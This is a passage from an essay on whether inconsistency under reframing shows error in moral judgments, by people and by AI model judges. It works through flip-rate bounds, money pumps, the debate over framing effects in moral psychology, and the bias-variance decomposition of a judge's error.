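These experiments checked only whether philosophers' verdicts were steadier than other people's, not whether they were better, so they don't establish that there are hardly any experts on trolley problems. Ethicists know the arguments for and against double effect much better than most people, and that knowledge may be valuable even if their first reaction to Switch depends on what they read a minute earlier. Horne and Livengood add that order also affects perception, memory and testimony, and nobody stops relying on those. Resistance to bias can also vary from one framing effect to another. In *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments*, Horvath and Wiegmann tested five framing effects and found that wording a question in terms of saving or killing clearly affected lay people but not moral philosophers,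 although the disease problem affected both.

Order invariance is also easy without expertise, since anyone who believes that killing is always equally wrong will rate Push and Switch the same in either order. A judge who never revises a verdict after hearing a related case may be failing to learn from it.

A tester can avoid much of this trouble by giving an AI model each case in a new conversation, so that no earlier case influences the verdict. To test whether the model learns sensibly from a series of cases, the tester can present them in both orders and ask for all the verdicts again at the end. If the final verdicts still differ between the two orders, that is much harder to excuse than a difference that appeared along the way.

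## Why inconsistency counts against a judge

A judge sides with the tenant when the prompt lists the tenant's answer first, and with the landlord when it lists the landlord's answer first. We may not know whether it was fair to keep the deposit, but we can still tell that the judge made a mistake. The argument has four steps:

1. Both versions ask the same question, which has one right verdict.
2. The judge gave them different verdicts.
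3. So at least one of the verdicts is wrong.
4. The versions differ only in something irrelevant, so something irrelevant changed the verdict.

The argument has two conclusions: the judge made an error, and something irrelevant caused it. That cause could be the order of the answers or, if the change was only noise, chance. The error matters to whoever received the wrong verdict. Its cause is also important because a judge who responds to the order of the answers will probably do so again in cases that nobody has tested.

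In *Dutch Books for Language Models*, Andrews and Sarkar (2026) showed GPT-OSS-120B a stock's returns over 60 days and asked, in separate conversations, how likely various outcomes were on the next day. The model's probabilities contradicted each other more when the prompt included an irrelevant remark, "My phone battery is at 70%, by the way." Noise probably explains little of the model's inconsistency, because 95% of its answers were identical in all five repeats.

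### How much error a flip proves

Take a set of yes/no questions, each asked in two versions, and let e be the share of all the answers that are wrong. If the judge flips on a question, one answer is right and the other is wrong, so half the answers in that pair are wrong. If the judge doesn't flip, both answers are right or both are wrong. Let f be the flip rate and w the share of consistent pairs that are wrong. Then

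$$e = \frac{f}{2} + (1 - f)\,w.$$

A tester can measure f without an answer key, but not w, which could be anything from 0 to 1. If w is 0, the error rate is f/2. If w is 1, it is 1 − f/2. A judge who flips on 20% of pairs is therefore wrong at least 10% of the time and at most 90% of the time. For a judge who never flips, the test leaves every error rate from 0% to 100% possible. (If there are more than two possible verdicts, both answers in a flipped pair can be wrong, so f/2 is still a floor but the error rate can reach 100%.)

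No analysis of the same answers can narrow this range. If the right verdict for any consistent pair were reversed, the judge's answers would look the same, but a correct pair would be wrong.

Gorbett, Shaham and Jana (2026), in *Decomposing and Detecting Shared Error Across Models*, prove a similar result for two models that check the same claims. They pair each claim with its opposite, such as "61 is less than 72" and "61 is more than 72". If both models accept both claims, they must share an error. If both accept only the false claim, their answers show the same agreement as those of two models that are both right. Without labels or further assumptions, the share of pairs in which both models accept both claims is therefore the best possible lower bound on their shared errors. In tests of 15 open models, from small ones to Llama's 405-billion-parameter version, contradictions revealed 30–78%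 of these shared errors after the researchers corrected for a tendency to say yes. The rest were missed mostly because at least one model had answered consistently.

The floor can also be well below a single judge's true error rate. The small models that Shaik and colleagues tested on JudgeBench flipped on 32–50% of pairs and were wrong on 31–40% of the pairs where they held steady. A judge near the middle of those ranges, with f = 0.4 and w = 0.35, has an error rate of 0.2 + 0.6 × 0.35 = 0.41, about twice the floor of 0.2.

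A similar result holds when the verdict is a number. If the judge answers x to one version and y to the other, and the right answer is t, the mean squared error is

$$\frac{(x-t)^2 + (y-t)^2}{2} = \frac{(x-y)^2}{4} + \left(\frac{x+y}{2} - t\right)^2.$$

The last term can't be negative, so the mean squared error is at least (x − y)²/4. It equals this minimum only when the right answer is halfway between x and y. For example, if a judge says the landlord should return $900 after hearing the tenant and $300 after hearing the landlord, at least one of those answers is off by $300 or more. Replacing both with their average, $600, removes the first term but not the second. If the landlord should have returned nothing, the average is still off by $600.

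Someone can also be slightly inconsistent and still be nearly right. Arkes, Gigerenzer and Hertwig (2016), in *How Bad Is Incoherence?*, imagine someone who is 99% sure that HIV does not cause AIDS and gives a 1% chance that it does. Those beliefs are coherent, meaning they fit together logically. Someone else gives a 99.9% chance that HIV causes AIDS and a 1% chance that it doesn't. These probabilities are incoherent because they add up to 100.9%, but they are far closer to the truth. The South African government under Thabo Mbeki held a view like the coherent one, and the resulting delay in treatment caused an estimated 330,000 deaths.

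### A steady judge and a better one

Suppose judge A never changes its verdict when a case is reframed, but is wrong on 30% of cases. Judge B changes its verdict on 20% of cases and is right about all the others.

| | Judge A | Judge B |
|---|---|---|
| Flip rate (f) | 0% | 20% |
| Consistent pairs that are wrong (w) | 30% | 0% |
| Answers that are wrong (e) | 30% | 10% |
| Error rate that the flips prove (f/2) | 0% | 10% |

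A tester who looked only at flips would choose judge A, even though A is wrong three times as often as judge B. If every user happened to pick the version that B gets wrong, B would still be the better choice, with errors on only 20% of cases. B would have to flip on 60% of cases to be wrong as often as A on average. Every flip involves an error, so a faultless judge must be consistent, but one judge can be better than another without being more consistent.

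Removing B's flips wouldn't necessarily make B more accurate, either. Suppose B tossed a coin once for each of the troublesome cases and gave that verdict every time. B would never flip again, but it would still be wrong on about 10% of cases, and those errors would be harder to find because they would be consistent.

Real models make many errors like judge A's. In *When Judges Agree and Are Wrong* (2026), 1,213 of the models' 2,014 errors (60%) were on questions they answered with high consistency when the wording changed. In 78% of these cases, the model gave the same wrong answer to all three reworded versions, so a majority vote would not have helped. Inconsistent answers were still more likely to be wrong than consistent ones.

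Leela, the superhuman chess engine that Fluri and colleagues tested, is closer to judge B. In a position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it put Black's chance at 0%. An engine that scored every position as a draw would pass all their chess checks but would be useless for choosing a move.

### Cases with no single right verdict

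The argument assumes one right verdict, but this may be false in a close case. If the carpet was half worn out, "fair" and "unfair" could be equally defensible, and a judge who gives one verdict and then the other may not have been wrong either time. *Logical Consistency Between Disagreeing Experts and Its Role in AI Safety* (2025) makes the more general point that a contradiction shows that some assumption is false but not which one, and the false assumption could be that the answer key is correct. The experts who compared chatbot answers for MT-Bench agreed with each other only about 80% of the time, which is fairly typical for experts, even in medicine.

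Philosophers disagree about what happens in close cases. In *Money Pumps, Incompleteness, and Indeterminacy*, Gustafsson discusses someone choosing between careers as a clarinettist and a lawyer. It seems reasonable to deny that either career is at least as good as the other. If the two were exactly equal, an extra $100 a year for the lawyer should settle the matter, but it probably wouldn't. The person may have no preference between the careers, not even indifference, or it may be indeterminate which preference they have. Ruth Chang calls such options "on a par", meaning that they are comparable in value, but neither is better and they are not equal.

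Close cases weaken the argument by an amount that we can calculate. Suppose that either verdict is acceptable in a share n of the pairs. Even if the judge flips on all of these, the remaining flips make up at least f − n of the pairs, so

$$e \geq \frac{f - n}{2}.$$

With a flip rate of 20% and no close cases, at least 10% of the verdicts are wrong. If 15% of the cases could go either way, that minimum falls to 2.5%. A tester could estimate the share of close cases from how often careful people disagree, although the estimate will be too high if some of those people are mistaken. Letting the judge answer "too close to call" is often easier. A judge who calls the landlord clearly unfair in one version and clearly fair in the other has misjudged how close the case is, even if either verdict is acceptable.

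Close cases are also unlikely to explain all of the inconsistency in language models. If a model's choices varied only because some options were nearly equal, a single ranking with random noise added should account for them. The choices would then satisfy strong stochastic transitivity, which means that if the model picks X over Y 70% of the time and Y over Z 60% of the time, it should pick X over Z at least 70% of the time. *Multiple latent orderings better predict language model preferences* (2026) found significant violations in every combination of model and dataset it tested, including gpt-oss-20b on moral dilemmas. These tests compared different options, not two wordings of one question, so they are only indirect evidence about reframing. But they suggest that a model may switch between several rankings, perhaps because it prioritizes different values at different times.

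### Values that conflict

Switching between values might be a reasonable response to conflicts among the values themselves. *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?* (Queloz, 2025) contrasts ethics with geography. If Paris is west of Prague, then Prague is east of Paris, and anyone who accepts one statement and denies the other is mistaken. Value pluralists, such as the philosophers Isaiah Berlin and Bernard Williams, think that truths about values may not fit together in this way. Honesty can require something that kindness forbids, and there may be no common scale for weighing them. A person who finds such a conflict doesn't have to give up either belief. If she tells the painful truth, she can still regret being unkind, because that was a real loss.

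Queloz warns that developers who filter out conflicting moral claims to make a model consistent may distort its understanding of morality. This is a serious challenge to anyone who wants a model's opinions about values to form a tidy system. But the conflicts he describes are between different considerations, not between answers to two versions of the same question.

Suppose the lease clearly allows the landlord to keep the deposit, but the tenant has just lost his job. A judge can consistently accept both "The landlord had a right to keep the money" and "It would have been kinder to return it", because both can be true. If the tester instead asks twice whether keeping the money was fair, changing only the order of the answer options, the conflict between the landlord's rights and kindness is the same both times. That conflict can make the case hard, but it gives the judge no reason to change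 the verdict.

Pluralism suggests that two judges can disagree without either being mistaken. Queloz thinks that when values conflict, someone has to judge which matters more in the situation, and that people can have good reasons for this judgment without a general rule. One judge may put the landlord's rights first and another the tenant's hardship. But a judge whose priorities depend on which answer is presented first hasn't really judged what matters more. Queloz quotes a remark by Williams that fits this case. If someone's beliefs change too often for internal reasons, Williams wrote, they aren't beliefs but "something like propositional moods".

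### The price of being consistent

Another objection is that, although inconsistency involves error, avoiding it can take more effort than it is worth. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Bounded Rationality* entry quotes an example from the statistician Leonard Savage. Someone who bets on a remote digit of π would have to calculate the digit to comply fully with probability theory. This would be wasteful if the calculation cost more than the prize.

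The philosopher David Thorstad goes further in *The accuracy-coherence tradeoff in cognition*. He argues that reasoners with limited time and attention must often choose between methods that make their judgments fit together and methods that make them accurate. One of his examples is a person buying a car.

| | Car A | Car B | Car C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Price | $19,000 | $18,600 | $17,800 |
| Safety rating | 4 stars | 2.5 stars | 1 star |

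The buyer takes the cheaper of two cars unless their prices differ by less than $1,000, in which case she takes the safer one. She therefore prefers A to B, which is $400 cheaper but less safe, and B to C, which is $800 cheaper than B but less safe still. But C is $1,200 cheaper than A, so she prefers C to A, and her preferences form a circle. She could avoid this by always buying the cheapest car, but that would be a worse rule because she would accept a much more dangerous car to save a dollar.

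Thorstad also considers a strong reply to the claim that coherence and accuracy can conflict. Mathematicians and philosophers have shown that, under common ways of measuring accuracy, moving a set of incoherent probabilities to the nearest coherent set makes it more accurate whatever the truth is. Averaging $900 and $300 in the example above similarly reduces the mean squared error no matter how much the landlord should return. Thorstad answers that these results compare finished sets of beliefs, not the methods people use to reach them. Becoming more coherent may require a different method, which may be slower or less accurate.

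This is a good reason not to choose a judge by consistency alone, and it may explain how a judge like B could arise, but it doesn't make any particular flip correct. The car buyer gains something by ignoring small price differences, whereas a judge gains nothing by favouring whichever answer comes first. At most, this habit is a by-product of a shortcut that works well elsewhere. In that case, the shortcut may be worth keeping even though it produces some wrong verdicts. The cost of checking also matters, and asking an AI model again with the answers swapped costs far less than a $1,200 deposit.

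The car buyer and the π gambler are also making their own choices over time, and people can learn things and change their minds between one choice and the next. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy points out that preferences that differ between two moments don't show that anyone held contradictory preferences at a single moment. But if a tester puts two versions of a dispute to the same AI model in separate new conversations, the model gains no information between them that could justify a different verdict.

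### Money pumps

The best-known argument that incoherence is costly is the money pump, which Gustafsson (2022) develops at length in *Money-Pump Arguments*. Suppose the car buyer owns car A, and a dealer offers to exchange it for C at no charge. She accepts because she prefers C, and then exchanges C for B for the same reason. Finally, the dealer offers her A in exchange for B and $50, and she accepts because she prefers A to B by more than $50. She now has the car she started with and $50 less, and the dealer can repeat the process. Gustafsson uses arguments of this type to defend several axioms of expected utility theory, the standard theory of rational choice.

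A Dutch book is a similar trap for probabilities, made up of bets that together guarantee a loss. In an example from Andrews and Sarkar, a model gave a 40.00% chance that a stock would fall slightly and a 38.33% chance that it would rise slightly, but an 81.67% chance that it would do one or the other. The first two add up to only 78.33%. Someone who bought a third of a $1 bet on each of the separate outcomes, at the model's prices, and sold a third of a $1 bet on the combined outcome would make

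$$\frac{0.8167 - 0.7833}{3} \approx \$0.011$$

whatever the stock did. Across 15 models, the average guaranteed profit per dollar staked ranged from 0.2 cents for GPT-OSS-120B to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Nobody can really place these bets with the models, so the profit is a measure of incoherence rather than a sum that anyone lost. It is also not a measure of accuracy. A forecaster who was certain that every stock would rise by exactly 150% tomorrow would be perfectly safe from a Dutch book.

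Exploiting a flip between two wordings is simpler. If someone would sell a bet for $40 under one description and buy the same bet for $60 under another, a trader can buy it for $40 and sell it back for $60, making $20. In a dispute, a party can similarly choose the wording that favours them. A landlord who discovers that judge B favours the first answer in close cases can make sure his own answer comes first.

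### Does incoherence cost people anything?

Arkes and colleagues doubt that such losses are common. They searched for studies of people with circular preferences and found 107 articles, none of which showed anyone being repeatedly exploited. They also found 1,036 articles on preference reversals and related effects, such as when people choose one lottery ticket but put a higher price on another. Only four of these tested whether the reversals cost people money. In one, 33% of choices were reversals at first, but the rate fell below 5% after nine rounds in which traders exploited the reversals. Hundreds of studies had shown framing effects, but apart from a few negotiation experiments, almost none had measured any resulting loss. In another study they cite, the consistency of 125 academics' beliefs about prostate cancer screening did not correlate with the beliefs' accuracy.

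As Arkes and colleagues say, a lack of evidence that inconsistency does harm isn't evidence that it does none, because hardly anyone had looked. Some evidence suggests that it does. In *Who Is (More) Rational?* (2014), Choi, Kariv and colleagues measured how closely people's choices in a large experiment fitted any single set of preferences. People who scored one standard deviation higher had 15–19% more household wealth, and the link remained after the researchers allowed for several other differences between people. But careful people may be both more consistent and better with money, so consistency may not have made them richer. The experiment also didn't measure framing effects.

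The learning results are less reassuring about AI models than about people. Someone who loses money on the same trade three times will start to notice, but a model that starts each conversation afresh won't remember the last one. The results also suggest that people regard their reversals as mistakes once they see the consequences, which is hard to explain if the reversals were reasonable.

More importantly, these studies measure whether inconsistency hurts the person who is inconsistent, but a judge's inconsistency hurts other people. If the tenant loses $1,200 because his answer came second, he is harmed even though the judge loses nothing.

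### Equal treatment

Suppose two tenants leave identical stains on identical carpets, and a judge sides with only one of them because they described the stains in different words. The tenant who lost has a complaint even if the case was so close that either verdict was defensible. He can accept losing a close case, but not losing because of his wording, since even a coin toss would have given both tenants the same chance.

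Courts face the same problem, and Arkes and colleagues agree that consistency is valuable there. They describe an experiment in which 27 judges, law professors and other legal professionals, along with 127 advanced law students, read realistic files from rape trials with DNA evidence. Some read the accuracy of the DNA test as conditional probabilities, such as the chance of a match if the defendant was not the source. Others read the same information as natural frequencies, such as how many people in every 100,000 would match without being the source.

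| | Conditional probabilities | Natural frequencies |
|---|---|---|
| Professionals who found the defendant guilty | 45% | 32% |
| Students who found the defendant guilty | 55% | 33% |
| Professionals who correctly estimated the chance that the defendant was the source | 13% | 68% |
| Students who did so | 1% | 44% |

A defendant's freedom could therefore depend on how an expert witness likes to present numbers. Arkes and colleagues recommend using the same clear format in every trial. If that format were natural frequencies, people would treat defendants more equally and understand the evidence better. They would also treat defendants equally if every trial used conditional probabilities, but they would convict more of them because of a misunderstanding.

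## The dispute over framing effects in human moral judgment

Some philosophers think framing effects are so common that nobody should trust a moral judgment without further support. Others think the effects are too small to justify that conclusion. Much of the dispute depends on how to estimate the chance that any one person would have judged differently under another framing from the difference between two groups who saw different framings.

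Sinnott-Armstrong (2008), in *Framing Moral Intuitions*, directs the argument at moral intuitions, which are moral beliefs that people don't infer from anything else. Someone who hears about the deposit and simply finds it unfair has an intuition. Someone who works out that it was unfair from the carpet's age has made an inference. Moral intuitionists hold that some intuitions are justified on their own. The argument against them runs as follows:

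1. If people form moral intuitions in circumstances that make them unreliable, and ought to know this, the intuitions aren't justified without confirmation from other beliefs.
2. Intuitions that are subject to framing effects are unreliable.
3. Moral intuitions are subject to framing effects in many circumstances.
4. People ought to know this.
5. So in those circumstances, moral intuitions need confirmation.

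Sinnott-Armstrong did not set an exact cut-off for "unreliable", but thought a 45% chance of error was clearly too high. A set of lecture notes on moral psychology, also called *Framing Effects*, quotes a further step that makes the argument much more sweeping: people should apply the general error rate to each intuition until they have a special reason to think it belongs to a safer class.

### From group differences to flips

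Demaree-Cotton accepts the first step of Sinnott-Armstrong's argument but not the second, because framing makes a judgment unreliable only if it is likely enough to change the verdict, and Sinnott-Armstrong never estimated how likely that is. Demaree-Cotton estimates it by subtracting the percentage of people who reach a verdict under one framing from the percentage who reach it under the other. If 90% of people call an act right under one framing and 20% under another, then framing would have changed the verdict for 70% of them.

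In an experiment by Haidt and Baron, Nick lies to Kathy about a defect in the car he is selling her. People rated the lie three times, with Kathy as a stranger, an acquaintance and a friend. When the stranger came first, 88% thought it was worse to lie to the friend than to the stranger. When the friend came first, only 66% did. The order therefore changed the answer for 22% of people, and the other 78% would have answered the same way in either order.

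Across the studies that found an effect, the share of people whose answer would have stayed the same ranged from 60% to 96% and averaged 80%. Three of the four lowest figures come from one study with only 25 people in each order. The fourth comes from replacing "Jim" with "you" in the story. Demaree-Cotton doubts this is a pure reframing, because readers know more about their own feelings and abilities than about Jim's.

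Demaree-Cotton concludes that 80% is enough to give an intuition some initial justification, but is not very confident about the exact threshold. When two framings produce opposite verdicts, the process is limited to being right half the time only if the framing settles everyone's verdict. People may have overestimated the problem by overlooking that condition.

But Andow (2016) points out in *Reliable but not home free?* that the 80% measures consistency, not reliability. If framing changes 20% of verdicts, that shows only that at least 10% are wrong. For framing alone to prove an error rate of 45%, it would have to change 90% of verdicts, and no study that Demaree-Cotton reviewed found an effect close to that size. Sinnott-Armstrong's argument therefore needs either a stricter standard of reliability or evidence of other errors.

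### What separate groups cannot show

Most of these experiments used a between-subjects design, in which each person sees only one version. Subtracting one group's share from the other's gives the number of flips only if the framing pushes everyone in the same direction. Suppose researchers could find out how each of 100 people would judge both versions of the deposit dispute. Here are two possible populations:

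| | Population 1 | Population 2 |
|---|---|---|
| Unfair in both versions | 50 | 30 |
| Unfair only in the tenant's version | 20 | 40 |
| Unfair only in the landlord's version | 0 | 20 |
| Fair in both versions | 30 | 10 |
| **Total "unfair", tenant's version** | **70** | **70** |
| **Total "unfair", landlord's version** | **50** | **50** |
| **People who would flip** | **20** | **60** |

A between-subjects study would find 70% against 50% in both populations, although three times as many people would flip in the second. In that population, 40 people flip in the usual direction and 20 flip the other way, which leaves a net shift of 20.

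In general, if shares p and q of the two groups say "unfair", the share of people who would flip can range from |p − q| to the smaller of p + q and 2 − p − q. For Nick's lie, the range is 22% to 46%. If exactly half of each group says "unfair", the study will find no framing effect, even though everyone might flip.

Flips in opposite directions are quite plausible, since a landlord who defends himself at length might persuade some readers and annoy others. Demaree-Cotton's figure for each study is therefore the smallest share of flips that the data allow. The average of 20% could still be too high for framing effects in general, because it leaves out comparisons that found no significant effect.

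Subtraction also can't show whose judgments change. As Demaree-Cotton acknowledges, an average of 20% could mean that everyone has a one in five chance of being swayed each time, or that a fifth of people are swayed every time. The second seems more worrying for anyone who might belong to that fifth.

### Asking the same person twice

In a within-subjects design, each person judges both versions of a case, so researchers can directly count how often judgments change. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021) tested four types of moral framing this way in *Moral framing effects within subjects*. They argue that between-subjects designs alone can't accurately estimate the size of framing effects. They conclude that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of "some of our moral judgments", a much narrower claim than one about moral intuitions in general.

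In this design, people may remember the first version and make their second answer match it, which hides flips. They may also change their answers for reasons unrelated to framing, which adds flips. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) measured how often this happens. They asked 288 people about six dilemmas in which someone could sacrifice one person to save others, and asked again about a week later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14% of people moved from "should do it" to "should not do it" or the reverse. The rate was 8% when a surgeon could kill a patient for his organs and 20% when someone could divert poison gas from five workers towards one.

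This human noise floor doesn't seem to come mainly from people thinking the cases over. Those who said they had changed their minds after thinking or talking about a dilemma accounted for only about a fifth of the reversals, and people who reversed once were more likely to reverse again a week later. A within-subjects study with a week between versions could therefore show a reversal rate of about 14% even if framing had no effect. Comparing separate groups avoids this problem because random changes in both directions tend to cancel out.

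Ordinary wavering was also spread widely, not confined to a small group of erratic people. Over the first two rounds, 46% of people never reversed, 33% reversed on one dilemma, 16% on two and about 5% on more. If everyone had the same 14% chance of reversing on every dilemma, those figures would be about 40%, 40%, 16% and 4%. People may differ more in how susceptible they are to framing. *Moral preference reversals* (2024) found that moral judgments can reverse when the task changes, and that this happened more among people who trust their intuitions more.

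### How large the effects are

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves, Sinnott-Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) is a meta-analysis that combines the results of 146 experiments with 49,564 participants. It covers only positive and negative wording, such as lives saved and lives lost. It reports the effect as Cohen's d, which for two separate groups is the difference between their averages divided by the typical spread of individual answers.

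| Estimate | Effect size (d) | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Between subjects | 0.50 | 0.44 to 0.57 |
| Within subjects | 0.67 | 0.45 to 0.89 |
| Between subjects, corrected for publication bias | 0.22 | 0.16 to 0.28 |

The within-subjects figure divides by the spread of each person's changes rather than the spread of people's answers. The two figures therefore aren't comparable, and the within-subjects figure doesn't mean that the effect is larger when people see both versions. The correction accounts for journals' tendency to publish striking results. McDonald and colleagues estimated that 93 results with weaker effects were missing, and adding them cut the between-subjects effect by more than half.

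If people's views follow a bell curve and the line between yes and no falls midway between the two groups' averages, a d of 0.50 means that about 60% of one group and 40% of the other say yes. That gap of 20 percentage points matches Demaree-Cotton's average. A d of 0.22 gives a gap of about 9 points. McDonald and colleagues' estimate is therefore very similar to Demaree-Cotton's, and their corrected estimate is smaller, although they present their results as evidence that moral intuitions are less reliable than Demaree-Cotton suggests.

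The estimates also measure different things. The effects tabulated in Demaree-Cotton's review come from changing the order of cases or the person in the story, although McDonald and colleagues describe it as mainly about positive and negative wording. Demaree-Cotton left out the disease problem because people respond to it by choosing a programme, not by judging whether it is right. In McDonald and colleagues' meta-analysis, about 85% of the results came from the disease problem or variations on it. Many people read "200 will be saved" as "at least 200", so some of this effect may not be inconsistency. The effect was still 0.46 in scenarios other than the original disease problem, but most of those were variations on it.

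The Experimental Philosophy Blog contrasts framing effects with priming, in which subtle cues are supposed to change what people think or do. Attempts to replicate priming experiments have failed badly, while framing research still looks solid.

### Changes in strength

Andow raises a different objection, which would hold even if framing never reversed anyone's verdict. Framing can change how strongly people hold a view, and the strength of a view matters when they weigh it against others. Suppose John and Jane both think that it is wrong to claim state benefits without a legal right to them, and that the state should support people with certain disabilities. If John feels strongly only about the first and Jane only about the second, they will probably favour different benefits systems. If framing caused that difference in strength, it changed which system they favour without changing their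 verdict on either point.

The argument is sound, but the evidence for it is weaker than it appears. Andow calculates large effects, with d between 0.74 and 0.95, for four trolley cases from the small study with 25 people per order. In three of them, the average rating crossed the midpoint of the scale (in the standard case, from 4.08 to 2.68 on a 1-to-6 scale), so many of the verdicts probably changed as well. In the fourth, the average stayed below the midpoint, falling from 3.24 to 2.12.

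Andow notes that when framing shifts all views by the same amount, only the weaker ones cross the midpoint of the scale. Firm views can therefore look immune to framing. Huang's logistic curve illustrates the same effect in AI models.

Andow suggests that philosophers rely on an intuition's direction and ignore its strength, though he doubts that they can fully do this. Even if they could, it wouldn't help much with the deposit, because the landlord and tenant may need to know how much of the $1,200 to return, and that depends on how strong each side's case is.

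### How much flipping is too much

The two sides largely agree on the size of the effects and mostly dispute how reliable moral judgment needs to be. In *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time*, Rehren (2020) replies to Demaree-Cotton that 20% unreliability would be too much, and so would 10%, since moral mistakes can lead to bad laws and even war, and nobody would accept scientific judgments that were unreliable that often. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong make a similar point about stakes, noting that an aeroplane needs to be more reliable than a skateboard.

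This comparison suggests that the acceptable rate of inconsistency depends on the purpose. A tenant who wants a first opinion can reasonably consult a judge whose verdict changes with the framing in 20% of disputes, but a court shouldn't rely on that judge alone. The kind of mistake matters too. Demaree-Cotton suggests that people might tolerate more unreliability if framing only led them to condemn permissible acts, never to approve of wrong ones.

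The practical difference between the two sides is fairly small. Demaree-Cotton claims only that intuitions have an initial justification, which other evidence can defeat. Sinnott-Armstrong asks people to confirm their moral beliefs, not to give them up. When a decision is serious and a second line of argument is available, both positions allow for checking the intuition against it.

### From one case to another

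A separate question is whether a flip on one case should make people doubt verdicts on other cases. Rehren compares moral judgments to a box of 100 thermometers, 20 of them inaccurate. He argues that if you take one out at random, you aren't justified in trusting its reading without independent reason to think it works. That seems too strong for everyday purposes, since the reading has an 80% chance of being accurate, but it is reasonable if a mistake would be dangerous.

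The analogy also assumes that nobody can tell which thermometers are likely to be faulty. Demaree-Cotton points out that people can judge very distant objects badly without being unreliable about nearby ones. Most framing experiments use strange dilemmas designed to be difficult, and even among these, some verdicts are much more stable than others. In one trolley study, 94% of participants found it acceptable to divert the trolley when the cases were presented in one order, and 78% did when they were presented in the other. For pushing a man into its path, the shares were 46% and 48%. Inconsistent verdicts about trolley cases need not make us doubt that torturing a child is wrong.

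However, dilemmas may be less unusual than this reply requires. In Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong's study, the correlation between people's answers a week apart was 0.66, within the range of 0.44 to 0.82 for other moral questionnaires. The comparison is loose because the studies used different scales and delays. McDonald and colleagues also found no significant difference between scenarios that put lives at risk (0.51) and those that didn't (0.43), though they had few of the second type.

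If reframing a case changes a judge's verdict, that is a good reason to doubt the judge's verdicts on similar cases that are about equally close, and a weaker reason to doubt verdicts on clear ones. Expertise alone doesn't protect a judge from these effects, since Schwitzgebel and Cushman found that order and framing affected philosophers too.

### Asking a model both versions

Flips are much easier to measure in AI models than in humans. A tester can give a model each version in a new conversation, with any memory feature turned off, so the first answer can't influence the second. Repeating this enough times to allow for noise shows which disputes the model flips on and in which direction.

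Verdict changes in opposite directions can cancel out if the tester reports only averages. Suppose a model sides with the tenant in 60 of 100 disputes under each framing. It may have chosen the same 60 both times, or it may have changed its verdict in as many as 80 disputes. The tester should count the changes dispute by dispute.

A model's flip rate also isn't directly comparable with Demaree-Cotton's 20%, which is the share of people who would change their verdict on a typical case. The flip rate is the share of cases on which that one model changes its verdict. A particular model could give the same verdict under every framing of a case that divides people.

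Andow's point about strength also applies to tests of AI judgment. A tester who accepts only yes or no answers will miss changes like the shifts to and from "uncertain" that Zhang and colleagues found, so it helps to ask for a rating as well.

How much flipping is too much is the same question for models as for people, but what a flip implies about other cases is easier to work out for models. A person can't judge a dispute afresh in different words, so Sinnott-Armstrong's rule of applying the general error rate makes some sense. The tenant, however, can put his own dispute to the model in several framings. If the verdict changes, he should distrust it, however rarely the model flips on other disputes. If it stays the same, he has a special reason to think that framing didn't decide it.

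## Why a perfectly consistent judge can still be unwise

A model may give the same verdict in every framing because it relies on a relevant fact, such as the age of the carpet, or because it applies the same bad rule to every dispute.

### Judges who never flip

The simplest example of a consistent but unwise judge is one who always sides with the landlord, even when the landlord keeps $1,200 for a carpet the tenant never stained. This judge says that keeping the deposit was fair and denies that it was unfair, blames the tenant no matter who tells the story, and picks the landlord's answer whether it is option A or option B. The judge therefore passes every perspective swap and change of order, as well as the fair/unfair test, which a model that always says "no" would fail.

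Anyone who asked this judge about a few different disputes would notice the pattern. A judge who follows one bad rule is harder to catch. Suppose a judge always sides with whoever the written contract favours, however unfair its terms. That judge will sometimes side with tenants and will reach the right verdict in most ordinary disputes. But if a lease makes the tenant forfeit the whole deposit for any mark on any surface, the judge will enforce that too. Retelling the dispute doesn't change the terms of the lease, so reframing will never change the verdict.

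A judge whose verdicts never change under reframing could still give any of 2²⁰ (about a million) sets of verdicts on 20 disputes with two possible verdicts each. One of these sets is right about all 20 disputes, and another is wrong about all 20. Every set gets a perfect score on a reframing test, because the test compares each verdict only with the same judge's other verdicts on the same dispute.

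### Bias and variance

The problem is easier to see when the verdict is a number. Suppose a judge says what percentage of the deposit the landlord may keep, and the right answer is 40. A tester asks n times, in a different framing each time, and gets answers x₁ to xₙ with an average of x̄. If t is the right answer, then

$$\underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - t)^2}_{\text{mean squared error}} = \underbrace{(\bar{x} - t)^2}_{\text{bias}^2} + \underbrace{\frac{1}{n}\sum_i (x_i - \bar{x})^2}_{\text{variance}}.$$

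Bias is the distance between the average answer and the right one, and it needn't involve prejudice. Variance is how widely the answers spread around their own average. The earlier equation for two answers is the case where n is 2.

| Answers in three framings | Average | Bias² | Variance | Mean squared error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70, 70, 70 | 70 | 900 | 0 | 900 |
| 30, 40, 50 | 40 | 0 | 67 | 67 |
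| 60, 70, 80 | 70 | 900 | 67 | 967 |

The first judge is perfectly consistent and gives the landlord $360 too much every time. The second contradicts itself but is never off by more than $120. A reframing test measures only variance, so it ranks the first judge above the second and doesn't distinguish the second from the third. The tester would need the number 40 to work out the bias, and doesn't have it.

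The framings a tester tries also affect how much of a judge's error appears as variance. Suppose the landlord should keep 40%, but the judge says 70% when the landlord tells the story and 10% when the tenant does. A tester who only rewords the landlord's version will get 70 every time, so the squared bias is 900 and the variance is zero. If the tester uses both versions equally, the average answer is 40, so the bias is zero and the variance is 900. The total error is the same, but the tester can now see it because the answers differ. More varied framings therefore expose more of a judge's errors, but not an error the judge makes in every framing.

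Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026), in *The Hot Mess of AI*, applied this equation to Claude Sonnet 4, o3-mini, o4-mini and the Qwen3 models. They usually collected at least 30 answers to each question and calculated the share of the error that was variance. This share runs from 0, when every error is consistent, to 1, when none is. It rose with the length of the models' reasoning, which suggests that errors are more erratic on problems that need a lot of thought. But Hägele and colleagues could measure this only on tasks with known answers, such as science questions and software bugs.

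Their measure counts all of a model's remaining error on a question as variance if the model's most common answer is right, as *An Investigation of Model Coherence* (2026) points out. A model that is wrong once in 30 attempts can therefore score about as high as one that is wrong ten times. A high share of variance means that a model's errors vary, however few they are, not that it contradicts itself often.

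### The fanatic

R. M. Hare made the best-known attempt in ethics to derive sound judgments from consistency. He required more than a perspective swap does, because people had to accept their own verdict when they imagined being the person it affects.

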